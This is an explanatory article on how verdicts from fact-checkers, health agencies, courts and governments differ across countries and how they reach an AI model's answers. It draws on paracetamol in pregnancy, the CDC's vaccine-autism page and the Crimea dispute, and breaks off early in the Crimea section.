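# How an AI model should answer when national fact-checkers and authorities disagree about a claim

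## What a verdict is and how it reaches an AI model's answer

The same AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, often serves users in dozens of countries, whose health agencies, courts, ministries and fact-checking organisations sometimes judge the same statement differently. On 22 September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began changing the label on paracetamol, known in the US as acetaminophen or Tylenol, citing evidence that use in pregnancy "may be associated with an increased risk" of conditions such as autism in children. A day later the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, left its advice unchanged. In *Use of paracetamol during pregnancy unchanged in the EU*, it said it had found "no evidence that taking paracetamol during pregnancy causes autism in children". A woman in Chicago and a woman in Milan could have asked the same model the same question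 that evening. The developer has to decide whether the model adopts one agency's view, sets out both, or starts from the studies.

A claim here is a statement someone has made that others can check, at least in part, against evidence. A verdict is a published judgement on a claim, such as "false" or "missing context". Some verdicts come from fact-checkers, organisations that investigate claims and publish their reasons. Others come from authorities, public bodies whose statements carry official weight. But authorities rarely rule on a claim explicitly. They issue advice, judgments and declarations, which a journalist or an AI model then turns into a "yes" or a "no", and many errors arise at this step.

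### From a claim to a label

*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations, divides fact-checking into three steps: identifying a claim that needs investigation, retrieving evidence, and assessing the claim against it. The work of the British organisation Full Fact shows how much judgement each step takes. Its staff search newspapers, websites and social media, helped by software that spots repeats of claims they have already checked. They drop opinions, which Full Fact says nobody can fact-check, and favour the remaining claims that are most likely to harm people.

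Fact-checkers then work out what the speaker meant. Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes checking a claim's underlying assumption as well as its figures, because a correct number can support a misleading point. The researcher usually contacts the person who made the claim, collects sources (at least two for the central point, unless only one exists) and sometimes consults experts. A second researcher reviews the article before publication.

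Full Fact ends its fact-checks with a written conclusion. Many other fact-checkers end theirs with a label from a rating scale, the set of verdicts they can choose from. PolitiFact, an American organisation, has six verdicts, from "true" to "pants on fire". The writer recommends one, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The Ferret's Ferret Fact Service, in Scotland, also has six verdicts, and two editors review each check.

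A label's meaning depends on the rules behind it. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker and rates a statement on the information available when it was made. A claim can therefore get a poor rating because nobody produced support for it, rather than because evidence contradicts it. *Our Methodology*, from Check Your Fact, another American organisation, includes a separate label, "unsubstantiated", for claims with too little evidence either way. An AI model that takes the label without the reasoning loses these distinctions and the date.

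### What the two main codes require

The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation in the United States, runs the main global accreditation scheme. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists five commitments: non-partisanship, openness about sources, openness about funding and organisation, openness about method, and honest corrections. Independent assessors test each applicant against 31 criteria. Signatories must apply the same standard whoever made the claim, set out the evidence on both sides, and check the key elements against more than one named source where more than one exists. The network refuses organisations if a state, party or politician controls their editorial work. It can accept organisations that take public money if the funder has no influence over the editing.

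The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) is younger and regional. More than 40 organisations helped shape its *Code of Standards* and approved it in 2022, and the network now has over 60 members. The code has many of the same requirements but gives more detail on procedure: two sources for the central claim, an edit by someone other than the author, a right of reply where appropriate and possible, and a correction note in the publication that contained the error. Two external assessors who don't know each other's identity examine each application, and admission requires a two-thirds vote of the governing body.

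Both codes regulate how fact-checkers work but don't determine their verdicts. The European code requires members to define any rating system they use, but neither code sets a common scale or specifies how much evidence is needed to rate a claim "false". Two accredited organisations can therefore follow every rule and still rate the same claim differently.

Accreditation helps distinguish fact-checkers from their imitators. *Fact-Checkers on the Fringe* (Montaña-Niño, Vziatysheva and colleagues, 2024) examined nine self-described fact-checkers in Russia, Brazil, India, China and Singapore, several of them government operations, and coded the latest 30 posts from each. None disclosed as much about itself as the IFCN requires. None had published a check that found a claim true, and most of the labels were variations on "false", "fake" or "rumour". The researchers warn against treating every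 unaccredited body as suspect, since some follow the professional norms but have never applied for accreditation. Others deliberately copy the form of fact-checking. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes War on Fakes, a Russian site that appeared the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and spreads propaganda laid out as fact-checks. It also describes a Russian-led alliance that replicates the IFCN's processes. A "fact check" heading is therefore weak evidence of anything, whether a person or a search tool finds the page.

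### How agencies, courts and governments differ

A health agency tells people what to do, often before the science has settled. In a letter to doctors, reprinted in *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy* (Makary, 2025), the FDA asks them to consider minimising paracetamol for routine low-grade fevers in pregnancy, while acknowledging that "a causal relationship has not been established". Advice weighs possible harms against benefits, and a small chance of a serious harm can justify caution. The FDA's advice to use less paracetamol is therefore not a finding that it causes autism.

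Courts settle disputes between parties, under rules about who must prove what and which evidence a jury may hear. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived hundreds of lawsuits by families who blame Tylenol for their children's autism or ADHD, as JURIST's *US appeals court reverses dismissal of Tylenol cases* (2026) reports. The court considered whether the trial judge had gone too far in barring the families' scientific experts. The judges did not decide whether the drug causes either condition. *Second Circuit Reopens the Door for Tylenol Plaintiffs Seeking Answers*, by the law firm Carlson Attorneys, accepts this even though it disputes the manufacturer's description of the ruling as merely procedural.

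A government's position can be less rigorous than either. President Trump advised pregnant women against the drug in the same month that the FDA issued its more guarded letter, and a head of government doesn't have to follow a code of method. On some subjects, though, the government's position is what people want to know. Recognising a border, for example, is a political act, and a fact-checker can confirm that a state has done it but can't rate the act true or false.

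### Five routes into an answer

The oldest way for a verdict to reach a model's answer is through the training text. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, which includes fact-checks, agency notices and news reports about both. These documents shift what the model tends to write, but the model does not store them as a list of rulings to look up. A verdict that thousands of pages repeat in English will usually influence it more than one that appears on a few pages in Estonian. Researchers who build automated fact-checking tools use verdicts more directly, as Altuncu and colleagues describe, by training the system to predict the label. In a general chat model, fact-checks are a tiny part of the training text. The user sees no source or date for the verdict, and no sign that the collection ended before an agency changed its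 advice. A reference that the model produces from memory may be wrong or may not exist.

Developers then train the model further on desired behaviour, using example answers and scores from human raters or other models. A verdict can influence this training without anyone quoting it. If the scoring instructions treat a certain health agency's advice as the correct answer, the model learns to agree with that agency, and perhaps to sound confident when it does. Users see the result when the model tends to hedge on one subject and answer without qualification on another. Some developers publish the general principles behind this training, but readers can't tell from those principles which example or score shaped a given sentence.

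Retrieval is the fetching of documents, usually by web search, for the model to use while it writes. The verdict comes with its author and date, and if the product shows links, the user can open the page and read the reasons. This is by far the most visible route, but users don't see the pages that the search ranked too low to fetch, and not all of them open the links. The language of the question also matters, since one typed in Italian is more likely to bring up the Italian regulator than the American one. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told a conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models, according to Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*. If she is right, the summaries are making it harder to fund the work they draw on.

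The operator's instructions come next. An operator is a company or public body that builds its own service on a developer's model, and it can place instructions before every conversation. A British pharmacy chain might tell its assistant to follow the national regulator on all questions about medicines. This is one way of doing localisation, which means adapting a model or product to one country's language, customs or law. Users normally see the brand but not the instructions, so they have to guess what the instructions contain.

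Country-specific filters work outside the model. Software inspects the question or the draft answer, checks where the user is, and blocks or replaces whatever the local rules forbid. Sometimes the user sees a notice. If the answer is shortened without one, the user can only notice the legal omission (information left out because a country's law requires it) by comparing answers with someone abroad.

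A model can draw on several sources for a single answer. Suppose its training text ends in early 2025 and it then retrieves the FDA's September notice. Its reply may combine older, uncited reassurance with newer, cited caution. The links make the answer appear to rest entirely on the retrieved notice, when part of it came from training text the reader cannot inspect.

### What the disagreement is about

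The test cases are the claims "taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism" and "Crimea is part of Russia". People can dispute either claim over the evidence, the standard of proof, the meaning of a word, or legal and political status, but the mix of these disputes differs greatly between the two.

The verdict on the claim that paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism depends mainly on the evidence, which leans clearly against it. Many studies have found more autism diagnoses among children whose mothers took the drug. But women often take it for a fever, and Fortune (2025) notes that studies using medical records cannot show whether the fever or the drug is connected to a child's later health. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a third factor produces the pattern. Comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in only one of the pregnancies removes much of the influence of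 shared genes and family circumstances. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reports on the latest sibling comparison to find no link. The British regulator, the MHRA, cites research in which higher doses brought no higher risk, although risk would be expected to rise with dose if the drug were the cause. A review covered in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) found that the apparent risk shrinks when weaker studies are excluded.

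The regulators largely agree on the claim as worded. The FDA calls causation unestablished and the EMA has found no evidence of it, so an answer that begins "agencies disagree about whether paracetamol causes autism" is wrong. They differ over how much proof doctors need before acting on a correlation. The FDA's commissioner invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a possible serious harm can justify caution before anyone has proved it. European regulators do not simply insist on proof. The MHRA also acts without a proven causal link when the potential risk exceeds the benefits, according to a British government question-and-answer sheet reproduced in the *Early Years Public Health Paracetamol and Pregnancy Safety Notice* (2025). The regulators weighed a contested signal differently against the known danger of a high fever in pregnancy.

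A verdict can also depend on the meaning of a single word. Check Your Fact describes a US official's claim that the country stopped 1,500 to 1,700 people a day "trying to cross illegally". The number was right only if it included people whom officers had turned away at official ports of entry, who were seeking admission legally, so the organisation rated the claim false. In the paracetamol case, the word is "association". The FDA writes that many studies describe an association, while the Italian regulator, AIFA, writes in *Use of paracetamol during pregnancy* (2025) that the data show none with an increased risk of autism. The Americans probably mean a correlation in the raw findings, and the Italians one that survives correction for confounding. Jurisdiction, the territory in which one set of laws and authorities applies, plays only a small part here because it affects what a medicine's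 label must contain but not the drug's biological effects.

The dispute over Crimea, by contrast, is mostly about standards rather than evidence. Russia annexed the peninsula from Ukraine in 2014 and clearly governs it, because Russian officials collect the taxes and Russian courts try the cases. The claim that Crimea is part of Russia is therefore true if "part of" means "governed by". If it means "lawfully belongs to", Russia's constitution supports the claim, while Ukraine and a majority of the UN General Assembly reject it. Some facts remain open to investigation, such as the turnout in the referendum that Russia held under military occupation. How free a vote must be before it counts is another question of standards. But Ukraine's constitution allows only a nationwide referendum to alter the country's territory, so in Kyiv's view even a flawless vote in Crimea alone could not have lawfully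 made it part of Russia.

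## How often fact-checkers disagree, and why

Two fact-checkers who examine the same claim give it the same label roughly two-thirds of the time. Researchers who read the articles behind the mismatched labels found that most of the differences came from the rating scale or from which part of a statement each organisation chose to judge. In the largest comparison, of two American organisations, researchers found one outright contradiction among 749 paired claims. This is reassuring about those two organisations but weak evidence about fact-checkers in different countries, because nearly all the comparisons have been made within a single country.

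### Similar counts, opposite conclusions

The largest comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), covered 22,349 articles that PolitiFact and Snopes, an American site that investigates rumours, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software paired claims with similar wording, matching 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims to a PolitiFact claim. The two organisations rated 521 of these (69.6%) the same and 228 (30.4%) differently. The researchers read all 228 and judged only one to be a real conflict.

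Chloe Lim made a smaller comparison by hand in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018). Lim gathered 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Washington Post's Fact Checker, all on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential race. Two people compared the titles and found 77 statements that both organisations had checked. According to Altuncu and colleagues, the verdicts matched on 49 of them. The organisations agreed more often on obvious truths and falsehoods than on statements in between.

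*Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023) compares how five organisations fact-checked Brazil's 2022 presidential debates. According to Altuncu and colleagues, the study covered 600 checks, of which 142 overlapped, and the organisations agreed on the verdict for 97 of those 142.

| Comparison | Fact-checkers | Overlapping checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
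| Lim | PolitiFact, Washington Post | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues | PolitiFact, Snopes | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Lelo | Five in Brazil | 142 | 97 (68%) |

Second-hand reports of these figures can be wrong. For example, Altuncu and colleagues describe the 228 mismatches between Snopes and PolitiFact as 6.5%, but they were 30.4% of the pairs. About 6.5% is the share of claims for which the other fact-checker had a matching claim.

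The three rates are close, yet Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high while Lelo finds "a widespread lack of consistency", because they define disagreement differently. Lee and colleagues set aside differences that come from each organisation's method and look for any that remain. Lelo attributes the Brazilian mismatches to conflicting methods and conflicting readings of the candidates' words, and treats those conflicts as the problem. Differences in wording or date can explain little in a debate, because every fact-checker hears the same sentence on the same evening. Someone who reads the full articles will probably agree with Lee and colleagues, but anyone who sees only the labels, as a model does when it retrieves a headline and a rating, faces the inconsistency that Lelo describes.

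### Four reasons for different labels

The most common cause, in 98 of the 228 mismatches, was that Snopes has more labels than PolitiFact. Snopes has five ratings from "true" to "false" and others such as "miscaptioned", "scam" and "satire", while PolitiFact has only six levels of truth. If a genuine photograph circulates with an invented caption, Snopes can call it "miscaptioned" but PolitiFact would have to choose something like "false", even though the two agree on every fact about the photograph.

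In 59 cases the organisations focused on different parts of the story. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that members of the US Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because a spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices.

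In another 57 pairs, the two fact-checkers had rated different claims. Snopes rated "true" the claim that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and PolitiFact rated "false" the claim that only one did. The software paired these claims because they share most of their words, although the two verdicts support each other. The same mistake could happen in the paracetamol case. "Paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism" and "studies link paracetamol in pregnancy to autism" also share most of their words, but only the second is accurate.

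In 13 cases, fact-checkers disagreed because they checked the claim at different times. On 9 April 2021, Snopes examined a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and called it "unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact called it "false", citing the Snopes article and noting that the rumour had been unproven at the time.

The last case is the contradiction. Ben Carson, a former US presidential candidate, wrote in a 2014 column that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took them to be the people he meant and rated the claim "mostly true". PolitiFact pointed out that "anyone" could include any American and rated it "mostly false". Even here, the two organisations had the same text and disagreed about the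 meaning of a word.

### Converting one scale into another

Any agreement rate depends on how the researcher lines up the labels. Lee and colleagues' conversion looks roughly like this, with "half true" as the natural partner of "mixture":

| PolitiFact | Snopes | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Real |
| Mostly true | Mostly true | Real |
| Half true | Mixture | Mixture |
| Mostly false | Mostly false | Fake |
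| False, pants on fire | False | Fake |
| No equivalent | Miscaptioned, scam, satire and others | No equivalent |

Snopes has no label matching "pants on fire", so those ratings were counted as "false" to avoid treating every such pair as a disagreement. On the remaining five levels, the organisations agree on 521 of 749 pairs, or 69.6%. Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" raises the number to 556, or 74.2%. The pay-rise claim's two ratings, "false" and "mostly false", differ on the five-level scale but both become "fake" after the merge.

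Merging the ratings brings only 35 more pairs into agreement and leaves 193 in disagreement. It can't reconcile "miscaptioned" with "false", because "miscaptioned" describes the kind of error rather than a degree of truth, so someone has to read the article to compare the two. Merging also loses information, because a correct point with a small exaggeration ends up with the same rating as a fully accurate statement.

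The 70% agreement rate is less certain than it looks. When Lee and colleagues tested their software on Lim's hand-labelled claims, a quarter of the pairs it produced were wrong. At that error rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be false matches. The researchers found 57 of them, but they read only the pairs with different ratings, so some 130 more could be among the apparent agreements. Two unrelated claims can easily get the same rating, because fact-checkers rate most of what they check as false. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's ended in "true" or "mostly true". Removing false matches from both groups in those proportions still leaves the agreement rate at about 70%. The count of contradictions is less certain, because the software also missed nearly a third of the genuine matches in the test, and conflicting readings seem most likely between differently worded versions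 of a claim.

Fact-checkers agree least about how bad an error is. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated statements Donald Trump made during his first term. The Post gives statements one to four "Pinocchios", with four the worst. Across the 109 statements that both had rated, the correlation was 0.45, where 0 would mean the ratings were unrelated and 1 that they moved together perfectly. The two agreed almost completely on statements PolitiFact had labelled "pants on fire", but those it had labelled "half true" received a nearly random spread of Pinocchios. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

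Markowitz and colleagues report near-total agreement on the simpler question of whether a statement was true or false. But their main source, the Post's database, contained only false or misleading statements, so it could hardly have shown disagreement. They also searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and found one. This is weak evidence of agreement, since the Post may never have checked the missing statements.

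All this supports the remark in a Poynter article on ratings (2017) that assigning one is "an editorial, not a scientific, method". The article, which was prompted by an early version of Lim's work, also warned that a rating can become the only thing readers notice.

### The claims that only one organisation checks

Studies of agreement can use only the claims that two organisations both checked, and there are few of those. About 6.5% of the claims checked by Snopes and PolitiFact overlapped. Markowitz and colleagues drew 100 of PolitiFact's checks of Trump at random and found that Snopes had covered 8 of them and FactCheck.org had covered 21. None of the shared checks conflicted on whether the statement was true. The Washington Post had covered 77% of the statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" or worse, but it had set out to catalogue every false or misleading thing Trump said in office.

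Claims checked by several fact-checkers are unlikely to be typical. They are usually popular rumours, which may be easier to settle than obscure ones. Broad political questions seem harder to settle. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three American fact-checkers on three contested subjects. All three fact-checkers accepted that climate change exists, but they disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism.

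Researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving all fact-checkers the same material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles after reading only the headline and opening. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople correlated with the professionals' average about as closely as the professionals' ratings correlated with one another. That would be unlikely if the professionals had been close to unanimous. Fact-checkers may well agree less when they don't pick their own cases, although one experiment with three fact-checkers is too small to establish this.

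### Letting the majority decide

Altuncu and colleagues report that researchers who build automated fact-checking tools typically settle conflicting verdicts by majority vote, with one vote for each organisation. Altuncu and colleagues object that this method assumes all fact-checkers are equally credible, equally thorough and free of political bias. Their dataset, FACTors, contains 2,977 claims that more than one organisation had checked, with 7,327 checks in total. They have not used it to test majority voting, and they do not give an overall rate of agreement.

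A more basic difficulty may be that more than half of the claims have only two checks, so there is no majority when the two differ. Three checks for each of the 2,977 claims would make 8,931, and the dataset has 1,604 fewer than that, so at least 1,604 claims must have exactly two.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are not always independent, so counting them can mislead. PolitiFact had read Snopes's article on DMX before publishing its own. If a third organisation had relied on both, a count would have shown three investigations when there had been little more than one. A simple count also gives an early "unproven" as much weight as a later, better-informed "false".

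The votes also need a common scale. Altuncu and colleagues converted every verdict into one of six labels: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable or other. They mapped 68 common verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 checks, then trained a language model on those checks to label the remaining 45,800 or so. The model was right 85% of the time in testing. The researchers reviewed its least confident answers, but the remaining errors could make fact-checkers appear to disagree when they don't, or hide real disagreements. The researchers would prefer to give more credible organisations more votes, but someone would then have to decide which organisations are more credible.

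### Across languages and borders

In *Lost in translation*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that fact-checkers had examined 10.26% of the claims more than once. Of those repeated claims, 32.26% appeared in more than one language. That is about 3% of all the claims, so a user who asks about a random checked claim will seldom find verdicts in two languages, though famous claims are an exception.

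To find repeated claims, the researchers used software that converts each claim into numbers representing its meaning, so that a Hindi sentence and its Spanish equivalent can get similar numbers. They linked claims whose numbers were close enough and treated each connected chain as one family. The claims at opposite ends of a chain may differ noticeably, and Quelle and colleagues found that claims change more when they spread to another language. False matches, which produced 57 of the mismatches between Snopes and PolitiFact, would presumably be more common in a comparison across languages, such as Polish and Portuguese. Verdicts are also unevenly spread across languages. In an earlier version of the study (2023), the same researchers counted 86 of 181 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network as working in English, against 11 in Spanish and 10 in French.

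None of these studies measures how often fact-checkers in different countries reach the same verdict on the same claim. Lee and colleagues came close when they added the Australian Associated Press to their collection, but fewer than 1% of its checks matched one from Snopes or PolitiFact. That left fewer than ten claims shared with either, too few for a meaningful rate. *From exported lies to verified truths* (Cazzamatta, 2026) examined 3,151 fact-checks from four European and four Latin American countries and found that 53% dealt with cross-border content. Vaccines and the war in Ukraine came up in many places, so there is material for comparing verdicts. But the study examined what fact-checkers focus on, and found that they gave little attention to one another except where proximity, migration or history connected their countries.

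Research on political leanings offers some indirect evidence. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (Singh, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to label whether articles from three American and three Indian organisations portrayed each politician or party positively, neutrally or negatively. The study's score is the number of positive portrayals minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total, and ranges from −1 to 1. It averaged −0.17 in the United States and −0.24 in India.

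Scores for Trump ranged only from −0.48 to −0.61 across the three American organisations. Scores for Rahul Gandhi, a leader of India's opposition, ranged from −0.07 at Boom to −0.66 at OpIndia, with Alt News at −0.28. This suggests that the choice of fact-checker affects the portrayal of a leading politician more in India than in the United States.

Singh and colleagues don't show that verdicts are biased. They measured tone, compared organisations only with others in the same country, and never checked whether verdicts on a shared claim matched. They define neutrality as equal praise and blame, so even a fair organisation would score badly if one politician made more false statements than another. They also cite the 30.4% mismatch between Snopes and PolitiFact without mentioning that all but one of those cases had another explanation.

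Interviews help explain why results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. *When Fact-Checking Is Not WEIRD* (Vinhas and Bastos, 2023) reports interviews conducted in 2021 with 37 people at 35 organisations in 27 countries across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) All the organisations had signed the international network's code, so they shared a set of professional rules with PolitiFact, but their circumstances were often very different. The interviewees discussed poor access to reliable sources, legal threats under laws against disinformation, and falsehoods that depend heavily on local context. They also saw strengthening social cohesion as part of their work. The interviews don't measure how often fact-checkers agree, but they suggest causes of disagreement that a comparison of two American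 websites would miss, such as distrusted official statistics or verdicts that are risky to publish.

The evidence is also narrow because the comparisons of published verdicts by Lim, Lee, Markowitz, Lelo and their colleagues cover only nine organisations, four American and five Brazilian. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that tracks them.

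## Cases in which national authorities and fact-checkers contradict one another

Nobody has measured how often verdicts conflict across borders, so the best evidence comes from individual disputes. Two of the disputes below are about evidence, one is about the legal status of a territory, and one is about a name. In the last dispute, each side denies that the other's fact-checkers are independent.

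### Paracetamol in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025 the US government took three positions on paracetamol in pregnancy. President Trump said that taking it "can be associated with a very increased risk of autism" and urged women to "fight like hell not to take it". The White House's press statement, *FACT* (2025), was milder, and the FDA's news release was milder still. FIGO, the international federation of obstetricians, called Trump's remarks "a concerning departure from evidence-based medical guidance" in *Paracetamol (acetaminophen) use during pregnancy and autism risk*. The British regulator, the MHRA (2025), responded on 22 September, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on 23 September and the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) on 24 September.

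| Date (2025) | Who | Wording on paracetamol in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | President Trump | "a very increased risk of autism" |
| 22 September | White House | "may cause long-term neurological effects in their children" |
| 22 September | FDA | "may be associated with an increased risk"; causation "has not been established" |
| 22 September | MHRA | "no evidence that taking paracetamol during pregnancy causes autism in children" |
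| 23 September | EMA | "we have found no evidence" that it causes autism |
| 24 September | WHO | "no conclusive scientific evidence confirming a possible link" |

Only Trump described the risk as large. The FDA's position is much closer to WHO's than to the president's. WHO says that "no consistent association has been established", while the FDA says that many studies found an association and others did not, which is nearly the same thing. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, stood beside Trump at the announcement but said on 29 October that there was no "sufficient" evidence that the drug causes autism, according to *What science says about Tylenol and autism* by CSPI, an American consumer group.

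Fact-checkers can exaggerate a disagreement between authorities when they restate what one of them said. Dubawa, a West African fact-checker, relied on WHO's statement for its article on Trump's claims. Its headline, *WHO dismisses Trump's autism claims, says they are not backed by science*, is stronger than anything WHO wrote about paracetamol. WHO reported a lack of conclusive evidence, which does not rule out some evidence.

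The practical advice overlaps as well. The White House cites a 2021 call by scientists for women to use "the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time", and the EMA gives nearly identical advice. The FDA commissioner's letter to doctors, reprinted by Makary, calls paracetamol the safest over-the-counter option for pain and fever in pregnancy. The remaining disagreement is about mild fevers. The FDA suggests that doctors consider using less paracetamol for them, while the MHRA warns that untreated pain and fever can harm the unborn child and tells women not to stop taking their painkillers.

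### The studies behind the paracetamol claim

The White House's list of evidence looks longer than it is because several items refer to the same research. The list includes two cohort studies, which follow groups of mothers and children over time. It also has a quotation from Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health, and headlines from Harvard, Mount Sinai and Johns Hopkins. The quotation and the first two headlines all concern one review, which Baccarelli co-wrote in 2025. The Johns Hopkins headline concerns the Boston Birth Cohort, which is already listed.

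In the Boston study, researchers measured traces of the drug in umbilical cord blood from 996 births. Children with levels in the top third had odds of an autism diagnosis about 3.6 times those of children in the bottom third. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.6 to 8.6. Cord blood also provides little information about what a woman took before the last day or two of pregnancy.

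Where other studies found a link, it was smaller. AU InforMed (2025), a bulletin from Auburn University's pharmacy school, cites a hazard ratio of 1.51 for autism accompanied by hyperactivity. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups receive a diagnosis, and 1 means no difference. For other cases of autism the ratio was 1.06, and the confidence interval included 1. Even at face value, these figures support a link with autism accompanied by hyperactivity rather than with autism in general.

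Scientific American's *Does Tylenol Use during Pregnancy Cause Autism?* describes the largest recent study, a 2024 analysis of nearly 2.5 million people born in Sweden. Autism was 0.09 percentage points more common among children exposed to acetaminophen before birth, or about nine extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. CSPI notes that this is a relative increase of about 5%. The increase disappeared when the researchers compared siblings (hazard ratio 0.98).

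Critics reply that the Swedish records show only about 7.5% of mothers taking paracetamol, whereas surveys in other countries often find half or more. Many of the "unexposed" children had probably been exposed, which would hide part of any real effect. The correction is small, though. If half of all mothers took the drug and the missing users resembled the recorded ones, the 5% increase would become about 10%, and that is before any comparison of siblings. (Recording errors do weaken sibling comparisons too, so the 0.98 isn't proof of no effect.)

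Reviews published in 2026 support the European position. A January review in a Lancet journal found no "clinically important increase" in autism, according to Chemist+Druggist's *‘No link’ between paracetamol and autism, says MHRA*, and the EMA added the review to its web page on 20 January. In September, WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026) reported on a review of seven meta-analyses with more than 3 million participants. The associations approached zero in the better studies. Dolan, describing what appears to be the same review, notes that small associations remained in some analyses. The studies therefore make a large effect very unlikely, but can't exclude a tiny one.

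American doctors' organisations side with the European regulators. The US Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine issued guidance calling the drug a "first-line" treatment, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*.

The litigation continues nonetheless. The July 2026 appeal ruling revived more than 500 lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026). The appeal judges said the trial judge had wrongly excluded testimony from three experts, including Baccarelli. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that their interpretations were acceptable on a question where scientists "may, and in fact do, disagree". Under this standard, a jury may hear an opinion that most specialists reject. By mid-October the court had refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *2nd Circ.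 Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, plans to challenge the experts again.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, used to state on its website that studies show "no link" between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 it rewrote the page, as National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) reported. *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026) quotes the new opening, which calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

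At first the CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", and added an asterisk. In a note, it explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator who chaired the Senate's health committee. The heading and the first sentence beneath it therefore contradicted each other, and a search tool could have fetched either.

The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the agency still calls the statement not evidence-based. By mid-August, Trump had issued an order on childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced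 evidence of a link.

WHO directly contradicts the CDC. In September 2025 it said that a "robust, extensive evidence base" shows childhood vaccines do not cause autism, and that its independent advisers had repeatedly reached this conclusion since 1999, including for vaccines that contain aluminium or the preservative thiomersal. WHO was much firmer about vaccines than about paracetamol in the same statement.

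The CDC's reason is literally true but almost uninformative, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Studies can only limit how large an undetected effect could be. Danish researchers who followed 657,461 children reported in 2019 that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had a hazard ratio for autism of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). At face value, these data make an increase of more than 2% unlikely.

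The CDC's word "infant" does point to a gap in that study, since children usually get this vaccine after their first birthday. Another Danish study, published in July 2025, covers the earlier injections better. Its researchers compared 1.2 million children by how much aluminium they had received from vaccines by age two. For each extra milligram, the hazard ratio for neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism, was 0.93. Kennedy demanded a retraction, objecting among other things that the study had no unvaccinated comparison group, and the journal refused. The lack of that group does limit what a comparison of doses can show, but if aluminium caused these disorders, one would normally expect more diagnoses at higher doses.

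Kennedy's department oversees both the FDA and the CDC, which have applied nearly opposite standards of evidence. The FDA warned about paracetamol based on an association with autism that weakens in better studies, while the CDC no longer treats large studies that found no association between vaccines and autism as enough for reassurance. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 may therefore describe the CDC's position on vaccines as the opposite of what a search would find today.

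### Crimea

Control is the easiest part of the Crimea dispute to establish. Armed men seized the regional parliament on 27 February 2014, and the European Court of Human Rights found, in a decision published in January 2021, that Russia had exercised effective control over the peninsula from that day. The court did not decide whether the annexation was lawful. An official body can therefore establish who governs a territory without deciding which state it belongs to.

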